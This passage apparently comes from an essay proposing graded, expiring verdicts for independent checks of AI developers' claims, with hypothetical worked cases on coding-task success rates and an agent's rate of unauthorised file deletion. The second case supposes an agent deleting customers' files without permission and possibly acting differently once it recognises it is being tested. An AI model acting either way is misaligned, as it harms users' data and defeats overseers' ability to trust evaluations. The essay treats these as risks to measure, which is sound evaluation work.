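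The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk criticises Kantrowitz's separation of facts from values in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). She argues that people can't debate the science apart from how they will use it, and that a court of scientists is elitist. Answering earlier critics in 1993, Mazur wrote that the small trials never had serious trouble separating facts from policy. Both have a point. Assessors can estimate how often an AI system fails without deciding whether the rate is acceptable, but someone has to choose which failures to count. The people those failures would harm should have a say in that choice before anyone writes the plan.

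The verdict proposed here gives each part of an announcement one of five grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | Anyone can check the claim without trusting the developer |
| Supported | Both groups completed the agreed tests, and the result met the standard set in advance |
| Supported on conditions | The claim holds if certain named assumptions hold |
| Unresolved | The evidence can't decide the question |
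| Refuted | The result met the agreed condition for rejecting the claim |

The claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true would count as certified, because anyone can rerun the Lean checks on the proof released in November 2026. The claim that Claude had the decisive idea would be unresolved. Assessors should also state in the verdict how much access they had. A "supported" grade is much weaker after a few weeks with ordinary access to a model, roughly the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels, than after months with internal documents and staff interviews.

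Formal grades create a risk of capture. A developer will advertise a good grade and lobby whoever awards the grades, much as debt issuers have pressured rating agencies. Critics of the science court also feared that its rulings would silence minority views and that readers would ignore the qualifications. Published dissents, rotating assessors and an open register reduce these dangers but don't remove them. The risk of capture will grow as more money depends on the grade, but if nothing depends on it, developers will have no reason to cooperate.

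Expiry dates limit the damage from verdicts that are captured, out of date or based on bad forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored an earlier tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. A verdict that relies on what models can't yet do should therefore expire soon.

### Worked case: day-long software tasks

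Suppose a developer announces that its new model completes 80% of day-long software tasks. (Both worked cases are hypothetical.) The assessors first restate the claim precisely: this version of the model, with a stated coding tool, one attempt and a $100 budget per task, completes about 80% of tasks that take an experienced programmer six to ten hours. A task counts as complete if the code passes hidden tests and a reviewer would accept it.

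If the true rate is p, the margin of error at 95% confidence for a sample of n tasks is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Setting p to 0.8 and the margin to 0.05 gives n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 tasks. This calculation requires the tasks to be independent. If the assessors took six tasks from each of 41 projects, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would double (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2). The 246 tasks would then give only as much precision as 123 independent ones, and the margin would grow to 7 points. The assessors therefore take each task from a different project.

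They also agree with the developer that the claim is supported if the whole 95% interval lies above 75%, refuted if the whole interval lies below 80%, and otherwise unresolved. The developer submits the model, the coding tool and its own test logs. The independent body picks two groups, and a program confirms that the hidden tests work.

Each group runs 123 tasks. The model completes 101 for one group and 96 for the other, a difference of 4 points. Two samples of this size could easily differ by up to 10 points by chance, so the groups have no reason to suspect each other's work. Across both groups, the model completes 197 of 246 tasks, or 80.1%, with an interval from 75.1% to 85.1%, which provisionally supports the claim.

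The findings then go on the register for two weeks. A programmer points out that solutions to 20 of the tasks were online before the model's training ended. The model had completed 19 of those. The plan included spare tasks for this purpose, and the model completes 16 of the 20 replacements. Its total falls to 194, or 78.9%, with an interval from 73.8% to 84.0%, so the claim is unresolved under the rule.

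A change of three tasks was enough to lower the grade, so the grade has to be reported with its interval. The developer can still truthfully say that its model completed about 79% of these tasks, give or take 5 points, which is nearly what it first claimed.

Timing the human programmers takes longest, because 246 day-long tasks would take one person about a year. But the independent body can build the pool before any model arrives. After that, running the tasks takes days, marking them takes perhaps two weeks, and the register takes two more weeks. The developer can release the model in the meantime if it labels the claim "unreviewed". The objection that checking is too slow to keep up with releases therefore mostly fails for claims like this one.

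The verdict expires after six months or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first. The assessors withdraw it earlier if corrections move the score by more than 3 points. They could quickly rerun 60 fresh tasks on an updated model, but with a margin of error of 10 points, the rerun would reveal only a large drop.

### Worked case: a failure rarer than one in 10,000

Another developer sells an agent that works on customers' files. The developer claims that the agent deletes something important without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions. By the 3/n rule, assessors need 30,000 sessions without a failure to support this at 95% confidence.

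An agent that meets the claim could easily fail that test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the claimed limit, the chance that all 30,000 sessions succeed is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. An agent with a tenth of the claimed failure rate would pass about 74% of the time. A developer should therefore claim a much higher failure rate than it expects, or run a larger test that allows a few failures.

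The assessors also have to detect any failures that occur. They search the session records with an automatic filter, and to test it they plant 100 improper deletions, of which it finds 80. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate could be as low as about 72%, so they raise the number of sessions from 30,000 to about 42,000 (30,000/0.72). One group runs these sessions, and neither the filter nor people reading a sample of the records find a failure.

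The other group tries to provoke a failure. It finds that when a disk is nearly full, the agent deletes files improperly in 3 of 200 sessions, or 1.5%. According to the developer's logs, disks are this full in one session in 1,000. If so, the problem adds only about 0.15 failures per 10,000 sessions. But if disks were this full in one session in 100, it would add 1.5 per 10,000, and the claim would be false. The 42,000 clean sessions don't rule this out, because the assessors used the same logs to decide how often to include a full disk.

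| Part of the case | What supports it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions go well | 42,000 tests | A failure that the filter missed |
| The filter catches at least 72% of failures | 100 planted deletions | Real failures that look unlike the planted ones |
| Full disks are rare | The developer's logs | Customers who use the agent differently |
| The agent behaves the same outside tests | Argument | Signs that it recognised the tests |
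| No other situation is as dangerous | Argument, after a search | One new example |

The grade is "supported on conditions", and the verdict lists the conditions in the lower rows. The developer can strengthen the case with a limited release of 1,000 monitored sessions a day for six weeks. This would add 42,000 sessions with real customers and fewer signs that the agent is being tested. At the claimed limit, about four customers would lose files, which may be acceptable if the developer keeps backups.

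It would be unacceptable if each failure could kill someone. The developer would then have to argue mainly from safeguards that work whatever the agent does, like the payment limit on a shop's refunds, and testing them might take longer than the model stays on sale. The objection about speed is valid for claims like that, and the developer must either wait or release a system whose safety nobody has verified.

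For the file agent, the assessors can write an exact rule for withdrawing the verdict. If the agent fails once in every 10,000 sessions and the filter catches 80% of failures, the filter will find about eight failures in 100,000 sessions. The chance that it will find 14 or more is less than 4%. The assessors therefore state in the verdict that it lapses if the filter finds 14 confirmed failures in the first 100,000 sessions after full release.
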